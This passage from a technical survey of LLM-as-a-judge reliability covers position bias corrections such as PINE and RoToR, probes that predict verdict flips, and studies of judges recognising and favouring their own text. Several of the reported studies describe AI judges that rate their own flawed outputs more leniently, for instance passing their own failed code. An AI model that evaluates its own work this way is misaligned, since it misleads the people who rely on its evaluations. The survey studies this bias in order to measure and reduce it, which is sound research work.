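The formula leaves out the position encoding, so the score doesn't depend on the order of the answers in the prompt. It also divides by length. In pilot experiments without this step, length bias replaced position bias.

The proof that PINE removes the effect of answer order goes layer by layer. The vectors that enter the first layer don't depend on the order of the answers. If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on it, neither do the importance scores, the reassigned positions or the layer's output. The verdict is therefore the same in both orders, provided PINE operates in every layer and head and for every token. The guarantee covers the order of the answers but not their names. Calling an answer "A" in one run and "B" in the other changes the input, which is why Egressy and Stühmer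 removed the numbering from the options in one of their tests.

### Effects on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on 23 datasets from RewardBench, where the better answer is known. Without PINE, swapping the answers changed the verdict in 10.2% of cases for Llama-3 70B and 39.2% for Qwen-1.5 4B, averaged over four categories. The paper's text gives a maximum of 48.0%, the 4B model's rate for chat, but its table lists 57.4% for the same model on safety. These rates depend heavily on the material. Llama-3 8B changed its verdict in 17.7% of cases on RewardBench, whereas *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts in 76.2% of cases for the same model on 1,120 other pairs.

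The table shows accuracy in percent. "Average" is the mean of two runs, one with the better answer always first and one with it always second. "Shuffled" is the accuracy from a run with the answers in random order.

| Judge | Full set: average | Full set: shuffled | Full set: PINE | Reasoning: average | Reasoning: shuffled | Reasoning: PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 66.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
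| Llama-3 70B | 77.3 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 51.3 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 53.1 | 53.1 | 58.2 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 60.5 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 74.5 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 72.8 | 71.8 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 83.9 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |
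| Qwen-1.5 110B | 81.5 | 81.1 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

Wang and colleagues use the shuffled run as the baseline for PINE's gains. Against it, eight of the nine judges improve on the full set, while Qwen-1.5 72B's score falls by a point. They suspect that this model was poorly trained, since the 32B version does as well without the correction, and they note that the newer Qwen-2.5 72B improves.

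The shuffled run is a questionable baseline, however. Random order should score about as well as the average of the two fixed orders, but for several judges it scores below both. Llama-3 8B reached 80.3% on reasoning with the better answer first, 66.0% with it second and 65.3% with random order. PINE's reported gain of 8.1 points for this judge almost disappears when measured against the average. Measured this way, PINE still raises reasoning scores by roughly 4 to 10 points for six of the nine judges, but the gain shows no steady trend with model size. On the full set, PINE changes most scores by less than 2 points.

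PINE also made some judges answer the user's question instead of comparing the answers, or fail to give the verdict in the required format.

A simpler correction is to block attention between the answers. Wang and colleagues tried three versions with two judges. Llama-3 8B scored between 55.4% and 56.5% on reasoning, compared with 73.4% with PINE, and Qwen-1.5 7B scored between 51.4% and 53.4%, compared with 63.0%. In the version that only blocked attention and kept the original positions, Llama scored much higher when the better answer came second (66.7% against 43.7%), as one would expect if rotary encoding favours nearby text. But Qwen scored higher when the better answer came first (60.7% against 44.1%), so that explanation doesn't hold for every judge.

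A judge may not need attention between the answers to compare them. Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM also blocks attention between options and gives each option the same starting position, but they fine-tune the model to work this way. Across five models and four multiple-choice datasets, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary models on randomly ordered options. The losses that Wang and colleagues saw may therefore come partly from running a model in a way it wasn't trained for. Set-LLM was tested only on multiple-choice questions, and nobody has shown that the result holds for long answers.

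Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found in *RoToR* that PINE's guarantee can fail when two texts have equal importance scores, because their original order can then decide which counts as nearer. In a retrieval task with 30 documents, limited numerical precision produced so many ties that PINE could not distinguish 42% of the documents. Their method, RoToR, avoids the problem by using one fixed ordering, such as alphabetical, for all layers and heads. Both methods lowered average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Llama-3.1 8B averaged 65.5% over different orders without a correction, 63.6% with PINE and 62.8% with the basic version of RoToR. Ties should be less common with two answers than with 30 documents, but Yoon and colleagues did not test RoToR on judging.

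For judging, PINE takes about twice as long as an ordinary run, or roughly as long as running both orders. A permutation baseline, which combines runs in different orders, did nearly as well on the full set, with scores of 65.9% against PINE's 66.7% for Llama-3 8B and 61.3% against PINE's 61.5% for Qwen-1.5 7B. PINE's advantage on reasoning was larger, at 4 to 5 points. Running both orders also shows which verdicts depend on order, which can't be seen with PINE.

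### Positional information in the residual stream

Blocking or redirecting attention in one layer does not remove what earlier layers have written into the residual stream. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this stored information matters. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 keys with values and asked for the value of one key. They changed the mask only in layers 2 to 8, so that the tokens of the requested pair could not attend to anything before them. Attention to that pair then rose in layers 15 to 20, and retrieval improved wherever the pair stood in the list. They had not changed the mask or the encoding in those later layers, so the effect must have travelled through the residual stream. But the altered mask also kept the content of earlier pairs out of the requested one, so it may have changed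 more than position.

Yu and colleagues then looked for single dimensions of the residual stream whose values rise or fall steadily with token position. They found such dimensions in models with and without position encodings, chose one, and multiplied it by a factor such as 0.5 or −1, but only where it affected the attention of the prompt's last token. This improved results by up to 15.2% on a benchmark in which the relevant document can appear anywhere in a long prompt. The tests covered retrieval and long-context question answering, not judging. A judge's activations contain related information, since *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) predicts from a single run whether the verdict will change when the answers are swapped. That doesn't show the same dimensions are involved.

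### Attention maps as explanations

The amount of attention the verdict token gives each answer may not explain the verdict, because a model can attend more to familiar text without preferring it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a similar measure to study self-preference, averaging attention over the tokens of each answer. Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version each gave more attention to their own answers than the other model gave to them, and the paper concludes that this contributes to self-preference. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) makes a comparable assumption when it treats the tokens that receive the most attention from the verdict as the most important for training.

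An attention weight measures how much of a token's value vector a head passes on, not how that vector affects the verdict. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a token in answer A whose value vector, at full weight, would raise the logit difference in favour of A by 0.1. It puts a weight of 0.1 on a token in answer B whose value vector would lower the difference by 2. The contributions are 0.06 and −0.2, so the token with a sixth of the attention has more than three times the effect. In later layers, the vectors at the second answer's tokens also contain information about the first answer, so attention to the second answer is partly attention to the first.

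Researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions since Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older architecture. In one film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed different weights that emphasised "was", and the prediction stayed the same. Across their datasets, attention weights correlated only weakly with the effect of removing a word. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found that such constructed weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so their existence doesn't show that the learned weights were arbitrary. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which input tokens mattered should use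 attribution methods designed to measure that.

Newer evidence from language models supports the sceptics who doubt that raw attention explains a model's choices. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) gave models 80 candidate answers to choose from. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini both chose early candidates too often, although Llama spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi attended more to later candidates. An attention map would therefore have predicted the wrong bias for Phi. Choosing among 80 answers differs from comparing two, but the step from attention to choice is the same.

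Attention weights can still be useful if researchers calibrate them against the measured effects of removing text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, removed random parts of prompts, measured how the probability of the model's response changed, and fitted one coefficient per head to predict those changes. The resulting weighted sum of attention identified influential text about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new prompt. A plain average over heads was often inaccurate.

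### Changing attention and observing the verdict

Researchers can test whether attention affects a model's output by changing it directly, but such changes do not always have a clear effect. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% in four small language models. Predictions did not improve in two of the models, possibly worsened in a third, and showed no net change in the fourth, although the researchers had confirmed the increase in attention only over short distances. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a clear effect in judges. Ablating the attention heads most involved in position bias reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while ablating random heads reduced it by about 3%.

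The comparison with random heads is essential. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examined a method that locates social bias in individual heads. The scores used to select heads correlated almost perfectly with scores based on response length alone, which suggested that the method was detecting length. But when Alam varied length through the prompt, length explained 1% of the variation among short responses, so that explanation failed too. Ablating the selected heads did not reduce bias, and results for random sets from the same layers varied so widely that a single random set would have been a poor control.

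PINE also intervenes on attention, but broadly. Once neither the attention mask nor the positions distinguish the answers, the verdict stops depending on their order, as the proof already guarantees. This doesn't identify the heads that produce the order effect in an ordinary run, and the formatting failures show that PINE changes more than the verdict's dependence on order.

Interventions also need a reliable way to read the verdict. Many experiments take it from the logits for the first token of the judge's output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict letter on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a choice between "A" and "B" on those pairs returned whichever answer came first. This made position bias look up to 42 points larger but usually changed accuracy by less than one point. An intervention that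 only makes a judge more likely to begin with a letter could therefore appear to reduce position bias.

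## Predicting from one pass whether swapping the answers would change the verdict

Running a judge with the answers in both orders shows which verdicts depend on order, but it doubles the number of judgments. Some methods run both orders only to find the pairs that need more computation. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025), for example, treats disagreement between the two orders as a sign of uncertainty and uses extra computation only on the pairs where the verdicts disagree. If the first run indicated which verdicts would change, many of the second runs would be unnecessary. *Will the Judge Flip?* tests whether a probe can predict these changes from the judge's activations in the first run.

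### Training the probe

The judge compares each pair of answers twice, once with answer A first and once with the order swapped. The label is 1 if the judge's preference changes between the two runs and 0 otherwise. The swapped run is used only to set the label. The label does not distinguish a general preference for one position from an effect of order on a particular pair.

The researchers prompted the judge for brief reasoning, then a confidence score from 0 to 100, then a single-token verdict. They recorded residual stream activations just before the verdict token at four depths: 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the layers, and the second-to-last layer. The probe is a logistic regression on the activation at one depth, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. It outputs the probability that swapping the answers would flip the verdict.

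The training pairs come from the benchmark in *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). Each pair has one correct answer and one with subtle errors, on a question about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. The same model wrote both answers, so style does little to show which is correct. Three sizes of Qwen3, with thinking mode switched off, and Llama-3.1-8B judged the pairs. All four judges produced usable output with the answers in both orders for 534 pairs.

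The researchers divided these pairs into five parts and predicted flips in each part with a probe trained on the other four. They kept pairs that shared a question in the same part, because a probe could otherwise score well by recognising the question. They chose the depth and the strength of the penalty using a further three-way split within each training set, since choosing the depth on the test pairs would have inflated the results.

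### Results on JudgeBench

The judges changed their preference in 31.5% to 50.4% of pairs when the answers were swapped. The highest rate was Qwen3-1.7B's, which is about how often a judge choosing at random each time would change its preference. The table gives the AUROC of the probe and of a baseline that doesn't use activations. The last two columns compare pairs only with others for which the judge chose the same answer, A or B, in the first run.

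| Judge | Flip rate | Probe | Baseline | Probe, same choice | Baseline, same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.504 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.635 | 0.527 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.315 | 0.762 | 0.668 | 0.744 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.373 | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.785 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.403 | 0.621 | 0.508 | 0.614 | 0.490 |

All four probes do better than guessing, but some are much more useful than others. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Predicting the average flip rate for every pair would score 0.234 for Qwen3-8B and 0.241 for Llama. The Qwen3-8B probe scored 0.150, but the Llama probe scored 0.234, so its predicted probabilities are hardly more accurate than the average flip rate.

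The baseline combines four features of the first run that don't require its activations: the judge's stated confidence, the difference between the logits of the two verdicts, the difference in length between the answers, and the judge's choice. The probe's AUROC is 0.062 to 0.113 higher than the baseline's, and the confidence interval for this difference excludes zero for every judge.

The judge's choice belongs in the baseline because it can predict flips by itself. If a judge chose the first answer in every pair that flipped but in only half of the stable pairs, the choice alone would predict flips with an AUROC of 0.75. The activation just before the verdict very probably encodes the coming choice, so a probe could use it too. When the researchers compared only pairs with the same choice, the probe's AUROC for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.850 to 0.785, which suggests that the choice had contributed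 to the probe's score. But the baseline fell further, and the probe's lead grew to between 0.108 and 0.126 across the four judges.

A stronger baseline might narrow the lead. The researchers read the logits after the judge has written its reasoning, and reasoning that declares one answer better may make the verdict letter almost certain, even if the comparison was close. The logit difference would then be a poor measure of how easily the verdict could change. The researchers also note that asking for confidence before the verdict may make the confidence score less informative, and that their linear baseline would miss nonlinear relationships among its features.

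### Transfer to MT-Bench, and a control for noise

The researchers then retrained the probes on all 534 pairs, froze them, and applied them to 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench, the set of 80 open-ended questions from Zheng and colleagues. Flips were rarer there, at 17.2% to 37.9%. The probes' AUROC was 0.685 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.735 for Qwen3-4B, 0.853 for Qwen3-8B and 0.734 for Llama, so what they learned was not all specific to JudgeBench. The researchers compared the probes with the baseline only on JudgeBench, so it is unknown whether the baseline would transfer equally well.

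Llama's probe did better on the unfamiliar benchmark, MT-Bench, than on its own, JudgeBench. One possible reason is that the probe partly detects how close the two answers are in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) studied judges that ranked school texts and student essays, and found that flips were concentrated among close pairs. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its preference in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and in 96% of the quarter furthest apart. MT-Bench compares answers from different models, so its quality gaps probably vary more than those in JudgeBench, which would make flips easier to predict from closeness.

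The researchers also checked that the flips were not random variation. When they repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no judge changed any verdict. Swapping the answers in those pairs changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. This control may fail for judges that run on a cloud service. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent identical prompts to four such judges ten times at temperature zero, which should remove randomness, and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed. For the least stable of these judges, some verdicts that changed after a swap would have changed without it.

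The probes may predict that a verdict is fragile in general, rather than sensitive to order in particular. When a comparison is very close, any small change to the prompt might change the verdict, whether it rewords the instruction or swaps the answers. The study repeated the prompt but did not test small changes other than order, so it cannot rule this out.

### How many second judgments a probe could save

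*Will the Judge Flip?* does not test a rule for choosing which pairs to judge again, nor does it measure savings. The following calculation is an illustration that the paper does not give. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, the probe's scores for flips and for stable pairs follow normal distributions with equal variance, and a developer sets the threshold so that it catches 80% of flips. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is

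$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.85 gives $d' = 1.47$. To catch 80% of flips, the threshold has to lie 0.84 standard deviations below the mean for flips, which is about 0.62 above the mean for stable pairs. About 26.6% of stable pairs exceed it. At Qwen3-8B's flip rate of 0.373, the developer reruns 298 of the 373 flips and 167 of the 627 stable pairs. That makes 465 second judgments, with 75 flips missed.

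With Llama's AUROC of 0.621, $d'$ is only 0.44, and 65.8% of stable pairs exceed the threshold. The table shows the results for both judges, at this threshold and at one that catches 95% of flips.

| Judge | Share of flips caught | Second judgments | Flips missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 465 | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95% | 712 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 715 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 912 | 20 |

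Rerunning 800 randomly chosen pairs would also catch 80% of flips on average. The probe needs 335 fewer reruns than that for Qwen3-8B, but only 85 fewer for Llama. For Qwen3-8B, the baseline without activations has an AUROC of 0.776 and would need about 555 reruns, about 90 more than the probe. These figures exclude training the probe, which requires labels from pairs judged in both orders.

How much missed flips matter depends on how the verdicts are used. On JudgeBench, the first verdict matched the reference in 60% to 69% of stable pairs but only 47% to 51% of flipping ones, so when a flip is missed, the verdict is about as reliable as a coin toss and makes a poor label for training another model. A ranking may suffer less. In the study by Brocai and Becker, Gemma-3-4B kept its preference after a swap in just 22% of pairs of school texts, yet its ranking correlated with the human one at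 0.676, close to the 0.691 of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its preference in 78%. However, both judges compared every pair in both orders, so a flip counted as a tie, whereas a missed flip counts as a win for one side. If the flips mostly favour the first position, the developer would at least have to randomise which answer comes first.

### The rationale comes before the activation

The probe's input comes after the written reasoning and stated confidence, so it may simply reflect them. Answer order affects both. In *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), judges compared two versions of a proposed machine learning experiment, one with a planted flaw. Even on pairs they got right in both orders, several judges reported lower confidence and wrote longer reasoning when the sound version came second. The arguments can also change. One judge treated the flawed version's exclusion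 of certain failures as a warning sign in one order and as an ideal solution in the other.

A hedged rationale, or one that describes the two answers as nearly equal, could therefore show any reader that the verdict is fragile. If so, a classifier that used only the text might predict flips as well as the probe does, and it would also work for judges whose weights are private. *Will the Judge Flip?* does not make this comparison. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, makes a related one. Probes on activations recorded before the model had written any reasoning did only modestly better than a classifier trained on the words of the prompt. Probes on activations recorded after the reasoning did much better. The timing of the recording clearly matters, but the classifier used only the prompt, so the result does not show whether a classifier that used the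 written reasoning would have matched the probes.

Two further tests would help with judges. One is to train a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the rationale begins. If it predicts flips as well as the later probe, the rationale is not the source of the signal. The other is to train a text classifier on the rationale and the stated confidence, then measure how much adding the activations improves its predictions.

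Neither test would show that the judge uses the information the probe detects. The researchers changed no activations, and they claim only that flips are decodable. A judge can flip without internally estimating how susceptible it is, and the probe may combine several properties that merely accompany flips, such as hedged wording or answers of similar quality. A low predicted risk of flipping also doesn't indicate that the verdict is correct, since a judge can prefer the wrong answer in both orders. Other probes try to predict correctness.

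### Larger judges and excluded pairs

The four judges have only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger judges can flip far less often. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured flip rates of 18.9% on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench for Qwen3-8B, close to the 17.3% and 37.3% in the probing study. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates on the same benchmarks were between 2% and 4%. Under the assumptions of the example above, but with a flip rate of 3%, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would send 282 of 1,000 pairs for a second judgment to find 24 flips.

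On the experiment proposals, which are harder to judge, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single runs but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A pair that it gets right in only one order counts half toward the first figure and not at all toward the second, so its preference changed in about 46% of pairs. Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that a panel of models solved in both orders, which raises this rate. A flip predictor would be useful for such comparisons, but only a company with access to the model's weights could train this kind of probe.

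The reported figures also apply only to pairs on which all four judges followed the output format in both orders. These make up 86.1% of the JudgeBench pool and 75.1% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Most of the loss on MT-Bench came from Llama, which gave usable output for 1,831 of 2,400 comparisons, while each Qwen3 judge did so for at least 2,380. A developer who has run the judge in only one order can't apply this filter, because it requires output from both.

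## Authorship: recognition of the judge's own text and preference for it

When one model both writes and grades answers, it may favour its own. This worry involves three claims that each need separate evidence: the judge can tell its own text from other text, it prefers its own text more than quality justifies, and it prefers that text because it recognises it. The third claim does not follow from the first two. Suppose post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, teaches a model both to write numbered lists and to rate them highly. The model will prefer its own answers, and may identify them by their lists if asked, but it would prefer another model's numbered lists just as much.

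### Asking a model what it wrote

*Style, Not Self* (2026) tested recognition by showing five models one piece of code at a time and asking whether they had written it. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on its own code and its accuracy on other code, ranged from 49.4% to 58.2%, where 50% is guessing. The answers mostly reflect how readily a model claims authorship. GPT-5 did not claim to have written any of 1,668 items, while Grok and Gemini claimed 58% to 97% of them.

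Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Linear probes on the models' activations separated the two well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. In a pilot with commercial models, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own chat messages AI-generated, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. A judge may therefore encode who wrote a text even when it answers that it did not write it. However, simple classifiers based on short word sequences also separated the texts well, so a successful probe may be detecting ordinary features of the wording.

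Content can identify an author too. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 80% of peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17% of other reviews.

### The predictability account

Arjun Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in 2024 that recognition drives self-preference, after finding that models which recognised their own text better also preferred it more. The main rival account is that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

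$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $t$ given the earlier ones, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because the model chose tokens to which it gave high probability. A judge that scores predictable text higher will therefore tend to score its own text higher, even if it does not recognise the text as its own.

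*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested this with eight judges and human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a collection of paired answers to users' questions. GPT-4 showed the largest bias. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 94.5% of cases, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed in only 42.5%. Some of this gap may come from errors in the human labels. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of these pairs, so the remaining pairs probably include a larger share of close calls and mistakes.

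For the six open-weight judges, the researchers then sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The researchers also split the pairs by whether they included the judge's own answer. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers, so authorship seemed to have no further effect once predictability was equal.

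The result rests on small models from 2023, most of which showed little self-preference. Researchers could not include GPT-4 because it doesn't provide the probabilities needed to compute perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues added newer Llama models, which also favoured predictable text more than people did, but the dataset contained no human ratings of those models' own answers. The Llama results therefore support a general preference for predictable text, not the claim that this preference explains self-preference.

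Predictability also leaves much of a judge's preference unexplained. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares answers in different languages, preference correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, the judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones.

### Why a style cannot be swapped

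Researchers cannot swap authorship as easily as answer order or labels, so it is hard to use a swap test to help decide between the accounts. In an unlabelled prompt, the judge can infer who wrote an answer only from its wording and content. Changing those also changes how clear, fluent and predictable the answer is, and any of these could explain a change in the verdict.

One substitute is to replace the judge's answer with a comparable answer from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, applied this to cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. Suppose a judge fails a mathematics problem that a reference model solves, and then votes for its own wrong answer. This could be self-preference, or the judge may be unable to tell right from wrong on a problem it couldn't solve. The researchers therefore gave the judge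 a wrong answer from a third model, again alongside the correct one, and calculated

$$\Delta s = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the answer in brackets.

On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than for other models' inferior answers. Across judges and datasets, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. That figure matches the plain average over 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries. In some combinations, the reduction exceeds 100% because the judge voted for the other model's wrong answer more often than for its own. Capping these reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so the control still accounts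 for most of the measured self-preference.

Some self-preference remained. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 19.3. The control can't show whether recognition or predictability caused this, because the replacement answer differs from the judge's own in both respects.

A researcher can also edit the judge's answer slightly. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and self-preference in cases where the judge's answer was the worse one. Replacing a couple of words with synonyms lowered both recognition and self-preference. Such a small edit should hardly affect quality, so it comes closest to changing style alone. But it also makes the text less predictable to the judge, since the synonyms were probably less likely than the words it generated,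 so both accounts predict the result.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style altogether in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 items from a shared list of 200 one-sentence story elements, then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. The selections still differed enough between models for a simple classifier to identify the source in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. Without authorship labels, the eight judges that used the scale properly showed no overall preference for their own selections after adjustment for quality and each judge's severity.

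The researchers then labelled selections as the judge's own or as another language model's, whether or not this was true. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label. The true source changed scores by only 0.02, but the researchers had paired selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels, so this does not show that the true source never matters. When they repeated the experiment with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

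Stating an identity in the prompt can therefore produce a preference, much as the human and AI labels discussed earlier shifted verdicts. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found a similar effect in word-association tests, where models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they took themselves to be. But neither result shows that a judge infers its authorship when nobody states it. Chae and colleagues also argue against the predictability account, because the judge didn't prefer its own selections even though they should be the most familiar to it. However, they did not measure perplexity, and a shuffled list of items that someone else wrote may not be especially predictable to the model that chose them.

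### Tests between recognition and predictability

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their judges decided whether an answer met individual criteria, and on two of the three benchmarks a program could check these decisions. They measure self-preference by dividing the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

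On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5 as a judge marked as passed 38.0% of the tests that its own code had failed and 1.9% of those that other models' code had failed, a ratio of about 20. GPT-5's errors are probably subtler than those of weaker models, and on tests that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12 for three strong comparison models. Even this lower ratio could arise without recognition or predictability, because a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it in the same way when it grades the code.

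Pombal and colleagues compared texts of similar perplexity for nine open-weight judges. If predictability alone explained the judges' preference for their own text, the ratio should have been about 1 in this comparison. In the most predictable quarter of texts, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on the medical benchmark HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Only the LiveCodeBench ratio is clearly above 1. Because a quarter of the texts is a broad group, the judge's own answers may still have been the more predictable ones within it. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers for a reliable comparison.

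The researchers also asked each judge whether it had written each text. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own code that it recognised and 0.72 for its own code that it did not. The ratios were much closer on IFEval, at 1.16 and 1.09. On HealthBench they were 1.01 and 0.78, so judges did not favour even the text they recognised. The LiveCodeBench result fits the recognition account best, but it is only a correlation, and whatever makes flawed code look correct to a judge may also lead the judge to claim to have written it.

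Predictability and recognition may not be fully separable. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured a model's uncertainty about the next token (the entropy of its output) while it read text. The model was less uncertain when reading its own text than when reading text by other models, even when a prompt told all the models to write as a pirate. A model could use this lower uncertainty to recognise its own text.

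### A direction for claiming authorship

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) was an early search for a signal inside a model that a text is its own. Llama3-8b-Instruct is a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. Given one text at a time, it distinguished its own writing from human writing with 52% to 66% accuracy on four datasets. The base model, which had no post-training, did no better than chance. When texts were shown in pairs, trimming them to equal length removed most of the Instruct model's ability to tell its own writing from that of other AI models.

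To find a direction for recognition, the researchers selected texts that the model had correctly and confidently attributed to itself or to a human. They asked again in a multiple-choice format, varying whether "A" or "B" meant "I wrote it", and kept the 290 pairs for which the model answered correctly about both texts. For each layer and each of the last ten token positions, they averaged the residual stream activations over the texts of each kind and subtracted one average from the other. The most promising vector came from the final token before the model's answer. Such a vector $v$ could still contain a preference for words such as "yes" or "I". The researchers therefore built a second vector, $n$, from simple prompts that elicited such words, and removed the part of $v$ that lay along it:

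$$v' = v - \frac{v \cdot n}{n \cdot n}\,n$$

Steering with this vector at layers 14 to 16 could make the model always claim authorship, or always deny it if the direction was reversed, regardless of who had written the text. In one demonstration, the model attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, then claimed to have written it when steered.

Steering shows that the vector can influence the model's answer. To test whether the model uses the vector, the researchers removed its component from the activations at layer 16, at the token where the model gives its answer. Claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, while answers to unrelated tasks did not change. This is better evidence of use than steering because the researchers only removed something the model had computed itself.

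It is less clear what the model uses the vector for. Removing it at the answer token made the model less likely to claim texts in general as its own, which is different from making it worse at recognising the texts it wrote. When the researchers instead removed the vector at the tokens of the text, the model became less confident in the correct answer in 53% to 58% of trials, compared with about 50% expected if the removal had no effect. The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. The vector may therefore represent text typical of assistants in general, not just of this model.

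Perplexity hardly predicted which text the model claimed, with correlations of 0.16 or lower, although the model would usually have done better by claiming the more predictable text. However, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) steered a model along directions related to entropy and strongly changed its claims of authorship. The effect came from activations outside the text being judged, and the same directions correlated only weakly with the model's unsteered claims. The paper explains the weak correlation by saying that the model combines several overlapping signals, so no single one correlates strongly with its claims. Another possibility is that these directions can influence the claims but the model normally relies on something else.

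### Activation signatures and the perplexity baseline

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) looked for self-recognition in models' activations rather than their answers. Four models each wrote summaries of one or two sentences for 8,192 BBC news articles. Each model then read its own summaries and the human-written ones while the researchers recorded its activations at one layer. They averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of summary apart. The baseline used only the summary's perplexity. They ran both methods with and without the original summarization prompt, which included the article. The table gives the AUROC.

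| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
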